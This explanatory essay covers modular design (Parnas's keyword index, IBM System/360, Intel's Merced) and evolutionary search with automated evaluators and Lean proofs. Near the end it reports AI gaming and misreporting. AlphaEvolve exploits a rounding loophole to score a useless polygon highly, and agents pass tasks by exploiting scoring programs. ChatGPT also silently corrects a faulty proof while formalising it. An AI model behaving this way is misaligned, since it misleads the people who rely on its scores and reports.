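Frenken and Mendritzki (2011), in *Optimal modularity*, calculated how many modules a system should have if somebody is free to build it in modules. They start from a system in which all N choices interact, and add one interface standard for each module. The standards do nothing useful by themselves but carry all the interaction between modules, so that once they are fixed, separate workers can search the modules at the same time. To be sure of the best result, the firm has to try every combination of standards and complete the modules anew for each. With M modules, each of N/M choices, and two options per choice, this takes

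2^(N/M) × 2^M = 2^(N/M + M)

periods. The exponent is smallest when M is the square root of N.

For 12 choices, the undivided search takes 4,096 periods. Dividing the choices into two or six modules reduces this to 256, and three or four modules reduce it to 128. Twelve modules of one choice each take 8,192 periods, twice as long as no division, because the firm must search through 12 standards for how the modules fit together as well as the original choices.

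Larger systems can have modules within modules, as Simon's hierarchies do. Frenken and Mendritzki show that the best number of layers is about the natural logarithm of N, so a system ten times larger needs roughly 2.3 more layers. A system with 100 choices should have about five. By their formula, a firm that uses two layers for such a system will search about 170 times as long as it needs to, while one that uses ten will search about ten times as long. They conclude that a designer who is unsure should err towards too many divisions.

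That advice considers only search time. Frenken and Mendritzki assume that creating the standards costs nothing and that the workers' groups match the modules exactly. They also acknowledge that the best modular design is usually worse than the best undivided one, although the gap becomes small in very large systems. They discuss a separate 2004 model, from which Ethiraj and Levinthal drew the opposite conclusion. In that model, modules searched at the same time without agreeing on changes to their interfaces, and more modules made the results more erratic. Frenken and Mendritzki don't claim to have settled the matter, and they note that one variant of the 2004 model also favours dividing finely.

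The disagreement comes mostly from differences in who controls the links. Extra divisions take only a little more time if somebody fixes the interfaces and the modules keep to them, but they add mistakes if each module can change what the others rely on, as with the pair of workers who kept swapping 01 for 10. A manager deciding how finely to divide a project therefore needs to know first whether anyone can keep the interfaces fixed.

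### What the models take for granted

NK landscapes use random numbers, which makes them easy to study but unlike most work. When a linked choice changes, the model replaces the old contribution with an unrelated one. But a slightly thicker wall usually makes a slightly warmer house, and an engineer who knows this can skip most of the combinations she would have to test on a random landscape. Random landscapes therefore probably overstate how long it takes to search a group of coupled choices, at least for people who know the field.

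The list of choices is also fixed. Marengo and Dosi admit that this leaves out one benefit of dividing labour, which is that a specialist who receives a piece of work may find new ways to divide it further. A fixed list also rules out the kind of insight that solves the domino puzzle. They suggest that a solver can escape a poor design by representing the problem differently. In the six-pair example, someone who notices that heat pumps go with thick walls can treat the two decisions as one choice between two kinds of house. Doing the same for every pair leaves six independent choices, which one person can settle in 12 trials.

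Perhaps the largest simplification in Marengo and Dosi's model, which they state openly, is that comparing two designs costs nothing and involves no errors. In practice, somebody has to put a changed part into the whole and measure the result, and the measurement becomes harder as the project grows. Moving one pair from 00 to 11 raises the value of a six-pair design by about 0.067, but it raises the value of a 60-pair design by less than 0.007, which a test with an error of one or two per cent would miss.

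A worker who can't detect his effect on the whole can judge his own part instead. The departments in Ethiraj and Levinthal's model do this, and some of their improvements harm the firm. When departments strongly affect one another, the firm's value rises and falls as they undo one another's work. Anyone who trains an AI system on short tasks has the same choice. They can score an hour's work by its effect on the whole project, which is hard to detect, or by its effect on one part, which is clearer but can miss effects on other parts.

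If AI agents made it possible to run a thousand times as many trials, a searcher who tests every combination could handle groups with only ten more choices, because each extra choice doubles the number of combinations. An agent whose context window holds 30 tightly coupled choices still faces about a billion designs. Seeing all the choices together helps the agent only if it also knows enough to rule out most of those designs without testing them.

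## Fixing the interfaces first: information hiding and design rules

Two workers who each control one of two coupled settings can avoid swapping 01 for 10 forever by fixing one setting before they start. Suppose the building firm decides that all its houses will have thick walls. The engineers then need only compare a boiler with a heat pump in a thick-walled house, and they choose the heat pump, which gives the better of the two good houses. A decision like this, fixed in advance and visible to everyone who relies on it, is called a design rule.

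The rule spares the two departments a discussion, but whoever writes it has to know which setting to fix. If the firm had decided on thin walls, the engineers would have settled on a boiler just as quickly, but the firm would have built a worse house. In the design with six such pairs, one rule per pair leads to the best result, worth 1.0, if the person writing the rules understands the pairs. If that person chooses the rules by tossing a coin, the average is 0.8, the same as for twelve workers with no rules.

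### One program divided twice

By the early 1970s programmers had good techniques for writing modules separately, but textbooks said little about where to divide a program. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program that makes a keyword index, which lets readers find a title by any word in it. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end until it has every rotation of the line, so "weak links matter" also produces "links matter weak" and "matter weak links". Then it prints the rotations of all the lines in alphabetical order.

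The first division follows the order of processing and has five modules. An input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each machine word (the unit in which the computer stores data). A shift module builds a table showing where each rotation starts, an alphabetiser sorts that table, an output module prints the result, and a master control module runs the others in turn. Parnas thought most programmers would divide the program this way. Each module works directly on the data that earlier modules stored in memory, so all the programmers have to know exactly how that data is laid out.

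Parnas chose the six modules of the second division so that each hides a design decision from the others, a principle he called information hiding. Only the line storage module depends on how the text is stored in memory. Other modules get a character by calling a function with its line, word and character numbers. The shift module provides the same kind of function for rotations, so other modules don't depend on whether it keeps a table or computes each rotation on request. The remaining modules are input, the alphabetiser, output and master control.

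Parnas then listed five decisions that somebody might later want to change, and traced which modules each change would affect.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected, divided by steps | Modules affected, divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All five | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a word | All five | Line storage |
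| Keeping a table of rotations instead of storing them in full | Shift, alphabetiser, output | Shift |
| Sorting everything at once | Alphabetiser, output | Alphabetiser |

The total is 16 module revisions under the first division and five under the second. Yet Parnas pointed out that the two finished programs could be identical when they run. The coupling between the programmers' jobs therefore depends on what each has to know about the others' work, and a different division can reduce it without changing the product. Heat flow in Simon's building, by contrast, doesn't depend on how an observer groups the cubicles.

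The second division also lets people start work sooner, because the groups have to agree on little more than the names of the functions and the values that pass between them. In the first division, they must design the tables together, and with care, because the tables affect the speed of every module. However, the second division requires many function calls, which can slow the program down. To avoid this, Parnas proposed a tool that would insert a function's code wherever another module used it, as many compilers now do.

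Parnas's comparison depends on which changes he listed. If a customer wanted each title's page number printed beside every rotation, the programmers would have to alter at least the input, line storage and output modules under the second division. Hiding a decision helps only if somebody has guessed that it might change. The index is also small enough for one good programmer to write in a week or two, so Parnas had to treat it as if it were a large project.

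Even so, Parnas found a mistake in his own interface. He had specified the order in which the shift module lists the rotations, which the other modules didn't need to know. This ruled out a version that produces the rotations in alphabetical order from the start and leaves the alphabetiser nothing to do. With hindsight, he called this a design error.

### IBM writes the rules for a family of computers

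Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark's *Design Rules* (2000) examines this way of working on a much larger scale. In their account, a few architects begin a modular project by writing the visible rules, which specify the modules, how they connect, and how to test whether a module conforms. Separate teams then design the modules, and each team can decide anything the rules leave open, because nobody else relies on those hidden details. Finally, somebody assembles the modules, tests the whole system and fixes any problems the rules didn't cover.

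Their main case is the IBM System/360, a family of computers that IBM announced in 1964. Until then, they write in a passage quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000), engineers had to design each new computer from the ground up. According to the Computer History Museum, IBM's first six lines of transistorised computers used incompatible software, which confused customers and frustrated the sales staff. In 1961 the company sequestered a task force in a motel for two months. The task force proposed replacing every existing IBM product with a single line, in which the smallest and largest machines would run the same programs and use the same tapes, disks and printers.

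Two of the visible rules were especially important. The first required all the processors to carry out the same instructions, so a customer could buy a larger machine without rewriting any software. The second set a standard connection between processors and other devices, which Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks (1964), in *Architecture of the IBM System/360*, list among the system's innovations. With that standard, an engineer could design a disk drive without knowing how any particular processor was built.

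IBM puts the cost of launching and establishing System/360 at more than $5 billion, though that paid for far more than the design rules, and describes the debates beforehand as "fierce". Frederick Brooks, one of the architects, says in a case study published by O'Reilly that the boldest decision was to stop developing all six existing lines. That meant customers who had to change machines anyway could consider competitors' computers that were compatible with their old ones. Brooks also managed the development of the new line's operating system, which was late and went far over budget.

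The rules also helped IBM's rivals. In a later article looking back on the book, Baldwin explains that the connections were too simple to patent, so other firms could attach their own devices to IBM's processors without permission. By 1980 more than 200 firms had entered the computer industry, and 80 per cent of them made modules rather than whole systems. IBM still benefited from the design. History of Information, a reference website, reports that direct descendants of System/360 brought in more than half of the company's gross income in 1982.

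Baldwin accepts the criticism that she and Clark inferred from this one case that industries generally divide where their products divide. She and Lyra Colfer later examined 142 cases, and in about two-thirds of them the boundaries between organisations or teams matched those between modules. In other cases, firms worked closely together inside a single module without losing efficiency.

### Why more modules can be worth more

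Baldwin and Clark also tried to put a value on modularity. A firm that designs a new module can keep the old one if the new one turns out worse. Financial economists call this kind of right an option. The more separate options a firm has, the more it gains from uncertain experiments.

Suppose first that a firm redesigns an undivided system. Let X be the value of the new design minus the value of the old one, and let X follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The new design is as likely to be worse as better. The firm gains X if X is positive and nothing otherwise, so its expected gain is

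E[max(X, 0)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

Now split the system into j independent modules, each responsible for an equal share of the uncertainty. The variances of independent quantities add up, so each module has variance σ²/j and standard deviation σ/√j. The firm decides about each module separately and gains about 0.4σ/√j from each. For all j modules, the expected gain is

j × 0.4σ/√j = 0.4σ√j.

With one module the gain is 0.4σ, with four it is 0.8σ, and with 25 it is 2σ. The total uncertainty is the same each time, but a firm with an undivided system must accept or reject the new design as a whole. If the new disk drive is excellent and the new printer is poor, a firm with separate modules can adopt the new drive and keep the old printer.

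Baldwin recalls a thought experiment based on System/360 in which a modular system could be worth 25 or more times as much as a comparable undivided one. A ratio that large requires repeated trials as well as splitting. If a firm makes 25 attempts at each of 25 modules and keeps the best version of each, it gains nearly 2 standard deviations per module, compared with 0.4 from a single attempt, and about 25 times as much in total as from one attempt at an undivided design. Splitting accounts for only a factor of five. The firm could get the other factor of five by making 25 attempts at the undivided design, which would cost about the same as all the module attempts if an attempt at one module costs a twenty-fifth as much as an attempt at the whole.

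The costs of design rules and testing limit how many modules are worth creating. Clark and Baldwin's *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (2002) estimates the value of a modular system by adding up the net option values of its modules and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture. The table sets σ to 100 and shows two ways costs might grow. In one, the rules cost 4 for each module after the first. In the other, the firm must test every pair of modules together, at a cost of 1 per pair.

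| Modules | Expected gain | After paying for rules | After paying for tests of every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 68 | 74 |
| 8 | 113 | 85 | 85 |
| 25 | 199 | 103 | −101 |
| 100 | 399 | 3 | −4,551 |

The best number of modules is 25 in the first case and eight in the second. Good rules save money partly by making most of the pairwise tests unnecessary, since a module that passes its own test against the rules should work with all the others.

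The model assumes that the modules are independent. If a new heat pump is worth having only with new thick walls, a firm that judges each module separately will reject both, and the square-root gain disappears. Baldwin raises a similar objection to her own theory: one change may be worthless without another, so it may have no definite value of its own. The model also assumes that following the rules does not reduce performance. Four modules gain 0.4σ more than one, so the advantage would disappear if the rules made the whole system worse by more than that.

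Engineers who tried to apply the theory kept asking Baldwin where to get σ. Analysts usually estimate the value of a financial option from past movements in a share price, but most designs have no such price, and she eventually concluded that estimating σ was impossible. Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001) applied the theory to Parnas's keyword index in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, and their results agreed with his conclusions. This is modest support, because their results depend on values that nobody can measure.

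### Intel's Merced chip

In 1994 Intel and Hewlett-Packard began work on a processor with a new instruction set, code-named Merced and later sold as Itanium. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2003) quotes Hamilton's 2001 account of the project. The architects divided the chip's functions into modules, and separate groups worked on them without knowing exactly how the modules would fit together. Hamilton compares the groups to subcontractors who each design one room of a house.

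When the team first combined the modules in a floor plan in mid-1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. The engineers tried to shrink their modules, but the modules kept growing as they filled in the details. Managers decided to wait for a new manufacturing process that would make every wire and transistor smaller.

Then the team had to make the chip faster. The slowest signals set the speed of the whole chip, so engineers looked for those signals and made small changes to speed them up. Many of these changes upset the timing of signals elsewhere, so other engineers had to rework their modules. According to Hamilton, a change to one module could affect the work of several hundred people on a team of as many as 500.

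Reports from the time support the outline. Gwennap (1998), in *Merced Slips to Mid-2000*, writes that Intel had planned to finish the chip in 1998, that its complexity was growing out of control by 1996, and that waiting for the new process moved the date to mid-1999. Intel (1998) then announced a further delay to mid-2000, and the first Itanium went on sale in June 2001. An editorial in Microprocessor Report (1998) blamed the size of the team and Intel's habit of having a few architects define a chip before hundreds of engineers designed the circuits. It argued that problems with a new kind of chip appear only when engineers put the whole design together and simulate it. The editorial relied on unnamed sources and only suspected that late redesign had caused the delay. Intel partly blamed testing that took longer than expected. Only Hamilton describes how changes spread from module to module.

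Merced's modules depended on one another in ways that a list of connections wouldn't show. They shared the area of one piece of silicon, so together they could be too large even if each met its own specification. They also shared a time limit, because a signal that crosses several modules has to arrive on schedule. Parnas could hide how the lines were stored because a slow line storage module still returns the right character, whereas a late signal on a chip gives the wrong result. Intel's architects could have given each module limits on area and delay, but to set limits that the modules could meet, they needed to know roughly how large and slow each would be.

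### Who knows the dependencies

People at IBM had that kind of knowledge. By 1961 the company had six lines of transistorised computers, and it had already used nearly all of the new system's tapes, disks and printers with other machines. Brooks had worked on an earlier IBM computer called Stretch, which, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ancient History of System/360*, missed its goals and embarrassed the company. The architects were writing rules for a kind of product that IBM had already built several times in less modular form. The *Microprocessor Report* editorial makes the same point about Intel, suggesting that its method might work well on its older x86 chips because long experience had revealed most of the main design issues.

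Baldwin found this limit in her own method. She and Clark mapped dependencies with a design structure matrix, a table that lists every task along both sides and marks which tasks depend on which, much like Simon's table of heat flows. Researchers have to fill it in by asking the people doing the work whose decisions their own work depends on, and those people may not be aware of all that they know. If a system has no detailed design or working prototype, researchers have nothing to trace. Brusoni and colleagues cite a similar finding by Rebecca Henderson, that an organisation needs enough experience with a problem before it can divide it without losing critical information.

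The experience can come from a related product. Parnas and his colleagues divided a programming-language translator into modules that hid decisions such as how to search and how to represent the machine's registers. The same division worked for compilers, which translate a whole program before it runs, and for several kinds of interpreter, which run a program as they read it. Many of the routines needed only slight changes. An engineer who has built one such translator knows much of what she needs to divide the next one.

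### Writing rules provisionally

A firm without such experience could guess at the rules and correct them when the modules failed to fit. Ethiraj and Levinthal assume that good designs come from evolution rather than foresight. According to Baldwin, most companies seem to work this way. They find it too expensive to trace dependencies, so they wait for errors, bugs and bottlenecks to reveal them.

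The work of correcting a rule grows with the number of modules that rely on it. Suppose a rule has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, and a wrong rule means two days of rework for each module. With three modules, the expected rework is 1.8 days, so it makes sense to guess and carry on. With 100 modules it is 60 days, and a month of study that would catch the mistake beforehand is worthwhile. AI agents working on one code base might cut the two days to minutes, but somebody would still have to find every module that relied on the old rule and test it again.

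A provisional interface is easier to revise if it promises little at first. If Parnas had left the order of the rotations unspecified, he could have added it later without disturbing any module. Once he had promised an order, he could withdraw the promise only after checking whether each module relied on that order.

Outsiders make revision even harder. Once customers had written programs for System/360 and other firms had built devices for it, IBM couldn't recall them for changes. Even a small company may put off a change that it controls completely. Cai and Sullivan's *A value-oriented theory of modularity in design* describes engineers who asked to restructure the software tool they maintained. Their managers refused because they feared interrupting the enhancements that brought in revenue and had no clear estimate of the benefits of restructuring.

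A firm may also fail to see that its rules need changing. Brusoni and colleagues argue that companies that have organised their skills around one set of modules are unlikely to learn of a better arrangement through ordinary work. Merced's engineers found out that their floor plan was wrong when the chip didn't fit, but a firm whose modules all fit a mediocre architecture gets no such signal.

In Ethiraj and Levinthal's model, extra modules made the results more erratic. Searches with too few modules were slower and could settle early on an inferior design, but with far too many, the design stopped improving. This suggests that a team that doesn't yet know the dependencies should start with a few large modules and split them as it learns what depends on what.

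## Automated evaluators and open-ended discovery

About two years into the Merced project, Intel's engineers put the modules together for the first time and found that the floor plan was wrong. If a program could have scored a complete floor plan in a minute, they could have tried thousands of plans and depended less on predicting how the modules would interact. A program that scores proposed solutions without human judgment is an automated evaluator. It meets the first of Simon's six conditions for a well-structured problem, which requires a definite test that a machine can carry out.

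An evaluator also breaks a long search into short tasks. An engineer who wants a better way of assigning jobs to the computers in a data centre may spend months on it, partly because nobody has agreed what "better" means. Suppose she writes a program that replays last month's jobs under any proposed method and measures how much capacity is left idle. Her search becomes thousands of trials that each take minutes and produce a number, and whoever proposes the next method doesn't need to remember all the earlier ones.

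### A search made of short trials

Google DeepMind published FunSearch, a system of this kind, in December 2023. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes it. One test was the cap set problem, which concerns points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be. With eight coordinates there are 6,561 points and about 10^1,975 possible collections, too many to try them all.

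FunSearch searched for a program that builds a good collection:

1. A person writes a program that takes the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it completes a line with two points already chosen. The person leaves open only the function that sets the priorities.
2. A language model reads a couple of earlier versions of that function, with their order showing which scored better, and writes a new version.
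3. The evaluator runs the program with the new function and counts the points in the resulting cap set. It throws out functions that crash or take too long.
4. A database stores the function with its score. The next prompt draws on this database, favouring functions with high scores.

One of the functions produced a cap set of 512 points, when the largest known had 496. The evaluator's count shows that a set of this size exists, but not whether a larger one does.

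DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, runs the same loop with stronger models. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaEvolve*, FunSearch changed functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite programs of several hundred lines and needs only thousands. The user typically supplies the evaluator (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

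AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. An evaluator that tested only for a working method with 48 multiplications would have given every earlier proposal the same score of zero. Novikov and colleagues avoided this by having AlphaEvolve improve programs that search for multiplication methods. The evaluator ran each program from many random starting points, then recorded the smallest number of multiplications that any run reached and the share of runs that reached it. A program that reached 49 in a tenth of its runs would outscore one that reached it in a hundredth.

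Google also used AlphaEvolve on the data-centre problem, with a simulator of its own data centres as the evaluator. The company reported that the resulting rule recovered on average 0.7 per cent of its computing capacity, which would otherwise have stood idle.

Other groups have since built open versions of the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. It also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems when all three had the same budget. These are the developers' own comparisons, but they suggest that the loop works with different models and doesn't depend on anything specific to DeepMind.

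### Keeping designs that score badly

If a database kept only the best program, the search would get stuck as soon as no single proposal could improve that program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to calculations on encrypted data, mentions two ways to avoid this.

The MAP-Elites algorithm sorts programs into classes by some property other than their score, such as length, and keeps the best program in each class. Suppose the building firm sorted its houses by wall thickness. Its standard house, with a boiler and thin walls, is worth 0.6, and a house with a boiler and thick walls is worth only 0.2. A search that kept only the best house would drop the second one. MAP-Elites keeps it as the best thick-walled house so far, and replacing its boiler with a heat pump then gives the house worth 1.0. This works because wall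 thickness and heating interact. If the firm had sorted houses by the colour of the front door, it would have kept a boiler and thin walls in every class, so whoever chooses the classes needs some idea of which choices interact.

The other way is to run several populations, called islands, that evolve separately and rarely exchange programs. FunSearch periodically emptied the worse-performing half of its islands and restarted each one with a good program from a surviving island. The islands are nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, because programs constantly affect each other's successors within an island but seldom do so between islands. If the islands exchanged programs constantly, they would soon hold much the same programs and reach the same dead end.

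### Partial credit and pass-or-fail tests

Counting the points in a cap set gives partial credit, because a slightly better proposal gets a slightly higher score. Some evaluators return only pass or fail for a complete solution, so the solver, like a thief opening a safe whose dials don't click, can't tell which parts of a failed attempt were right. How much the missing feedback matters depends on how good the solver is.

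Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the solver has a chance p of writing each step correctly. If the evaluator checks each step, the solver can repeat a step until it is right, which takes 1/p attempts on average, or 10/p for the whole solution. If the evaluator tests only complete solutions, the solver has to rewrite all ten steps after each failure, and it writes 10/p^10 steps on average.

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps written, with each step checked | Steps written, with only the whole checked |
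|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^31 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 100 billion |
| 1 in 2 | 20 | 10,240 |
| 9 in 10 | 11 | 29 |

A weak solver needs partial credit no matter how much computing power it has, but a strong solver can do without it by using less than three times as much computing power. Today's models may therefore solve a problem that models couldn't solve two years ago, with the same pass-or-fail test, even though nobody has found a way to score partial solutions. A capable solver can also notice when a step looks wrong, which gives it its own unreliable form of partial credit.

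The difference matters more to trainers who want to use only short tasks. If a program can score each step, they can reward the step as soon as the model takes it. If a program can score only the finished solution, and reaching it takes days, they have to train on the whole task or find an overseer who can judge the steps.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians now have good mechanical proof checkers of the kind Simon mentioned. The most widely used in recent AI work is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step.

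Lean also makes proofs easy to divide among workers. Someone states the lemmas that a theorem needs, puts a placeholder where each lemma's proof should go, and has Lean check that the theorem follows from them. The workers can then prove the lemmas separately and in any order. A lemma's statement is a very strict interface, because nothing that uses the lemma depends on its proof. Lean also checks each lemma separately, so the workers can measure partial progress. But Lean can't check whether the lemmas are well chosen. One of them may be false, and the team may learn this only after proving all the others.

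In its largest projects, OpenAI seems to have used Lean mainly to check work after the search was over. The company announced in October 2026 that its models had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. According to the announcement, which Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the written proof dates from 9 September and the finished Lean version from 16 October.

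### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a Scientific American report that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. As far as the published accounts show, these were short tasks, and no evaluator scored partial proofs along the way.

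If each family answers one of the problems, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of them. Outsiders can't check this figure or learn what the failures had in common. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model didn't solve.

Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Faulty parts spread this way when people build on them before anyone has tested them. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

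Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some researchers have started using the material anyway. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the families for lemmas and constructions that might be useful elsewhere, and left the question of their validity for later.

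AI reviewers can look for mistakes in proofs that have not been formalized in Lean, but they miss many. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, a reviewing system that uses no formal checker. It was run on 11 OpenAI preprints that claimed to solve central problems, and it found a significant mistake in each that OpenAI's own models had overlooked. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts confirmed the mistakes but that the main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Other AI systems had checked that draft in twelve rounds and found nothing wrong. If each round had had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been 1 in 4,096.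 Either the error must have been very hard to find or the reviewers tended to miss the same kinds of errors, and in both cases another round of the same kind would have helped little.

### What a Lean proof confirms

A Lean proof confirms that a correctly stated theorem is true, but not that the proof people read is valid. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without pointing out the change. Lean accepted the result, even though the original argument was wrong.

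Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in a much larger proof. In September OpenAI had announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time, and had published a paper with a Lean version. One estimate needs four extra derivatives of a function to control the result in the paper, but five in Lean. Another bound differs in both form and proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

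The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants the theorem, but it can mislead a mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the paper, because Lean may have confirmed a weaker lemma with much the same description. A theorem with a Lean proof is a stable intermediate form, but the steps in the accompanying paper may not be.

A checked proof may also be very hard to divide into parts that a reader can understand separately. One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which sets limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answers to many problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate but apparently no human had yet understood it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years. To learn what one component of the proof was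 supposed to guarantee, she had to ask GPT-6 Astra, which pieced the answer together from claims all over the paper. A human author would normally state such a guarantee in one place so that readers could rely on it without following every detail. A machine checker can verify the proof without such a statement, so rewarding a model only for passing the check would not encourage it to include one.

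### Two problems out of 68

A perfect evaluator does not necessarily make a problem easier to solve. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which a website now tracks. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that Bloom chose for interest and difficulty from the 652 still open. To solve one, an AI system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the benchmark, allows each model one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four systems solved none.

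These problems meet Simon's first condition as well as any problem could. The difficulty is meeting his sixth, which requires the search to take a practicable amount of computing. A proof checker accepts only complete proofs, and a model that has confirmed twenty lemmas about an open problem may be no closer to settling it.

AI systems have scored much higher under the same checker on theorems that mathematicians had already proved. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) sets AI systems 50 theorems from this leading journal, and by 2 October the best entrant had proved 40 of them in Lean. Mathematicians had already divided these proofs into lemmas and shown that the lemmas suffice. The comparison is loose, because Bloom chose his problems partly for their difficulty and the Annals entrants didn't work to a fixed budget. Still, the higher scores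 fit the earlier point that finding a good way to divide a problem can be the hardest part of solving it.

The low score also soon became outdated. Epoch AI reports that by the end of October, people and AI systems had solved a combined 17 of the 68 problems, counting solutions from any source. The score of two out of 68 reflects what one model could do in one attempt for $300, and more attempts or other methods can evidently solve more.

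### Tests that reward the wrong thing

An evaluator's mistakes matter more as the search gets longer. Suppose an evaluator wrongly passes one bad proposal in 10,000, and one proposal in 100,000 is a real solution. Among a million proposals, about 100 bad ones and 10 good ones will pass, so about ten in eleven of those that pass are wrong. Someone who tested only a few proposals by hand would probably never learn that the evaluator was faulty.

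In practice the odds are worse, because a search that favours high scores moves towards answers that the evaluator wrongly scores highly. Terence Tao, who worked with AlphaEvolve on many mathematical problems, gave an example on his blog in November 2025. He and his colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. Their evaluator allowed for tiny rounding errors in the distances. AlphaEvolve placed many corners in almost the same spot, so the evaluator couldn't tell the distances apart and gave a useless shape a high score. Tao wrote that it took considerable human effort to design evaluators without such loopholes, for instance by using exact arithmetic.

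Evaluators can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and an evaluator scores each answer by running tests on the code. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 per cent of these tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or one in six of the whole set, even if all the others are sound. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. Laboratories had been comparing their models by differences of a few percentage points on this benchmark.

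Experts make such mistakes too. Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, but in June 2026 its owners released an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

When an AI agent exploits a test, evaluators have to decide how to count the result. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves 40 properly, passes another 20 by exploiting the scoring program, and fails the rest. Its success rate is 60 per cent if the exploits count as successes, 40 per cent if they count as failures, and 50 per cent if they are left out. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, so the choice of rule can change the horizon substantially. In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6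 Sol, which differ in how they score cheating, and said the figures weren't robust.

### Who writes the evaluator

AlphaEvolve's users must supply a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a way of scoring the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts worked with the system on mathematics, found that this took them many months. They often discovered what they needed to specify only after seeing what the search produced. When a result scored well but was useless, they noticed a constraint they had forgotten to write down, changed the evaluator and started again.

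This closely resembles Simon's account of the architect. Each search is well structured throughout, and the experts change the problem between searches, as his noticing mechanism does. Much of the ill-structured work has therefore moved into writing the evaluator. There is also less of it, because the experts no longer have to find the solutions themselves and a good evaluator can serve many searches. Simon's answer to those who thought preparation was the real problem solving also applies here. A second search with a finished evaluator takes much less work than the first, but somebody still has to run it.

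The work needed to prepare problems and their checkers varies a great deal. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems, each with its own checking program. One is to find a curve of a certain type with a rare arithmetical property. Such a curve is hard to find but easy to confirm. Epoch AI says that the problems and checking programs take a lot of labour to produce, and that paying mathematicians is its main cost. With Lean, by contrast, everybody uses the same checker, and anyone posing a new problem has to write only the statement of the theorem.

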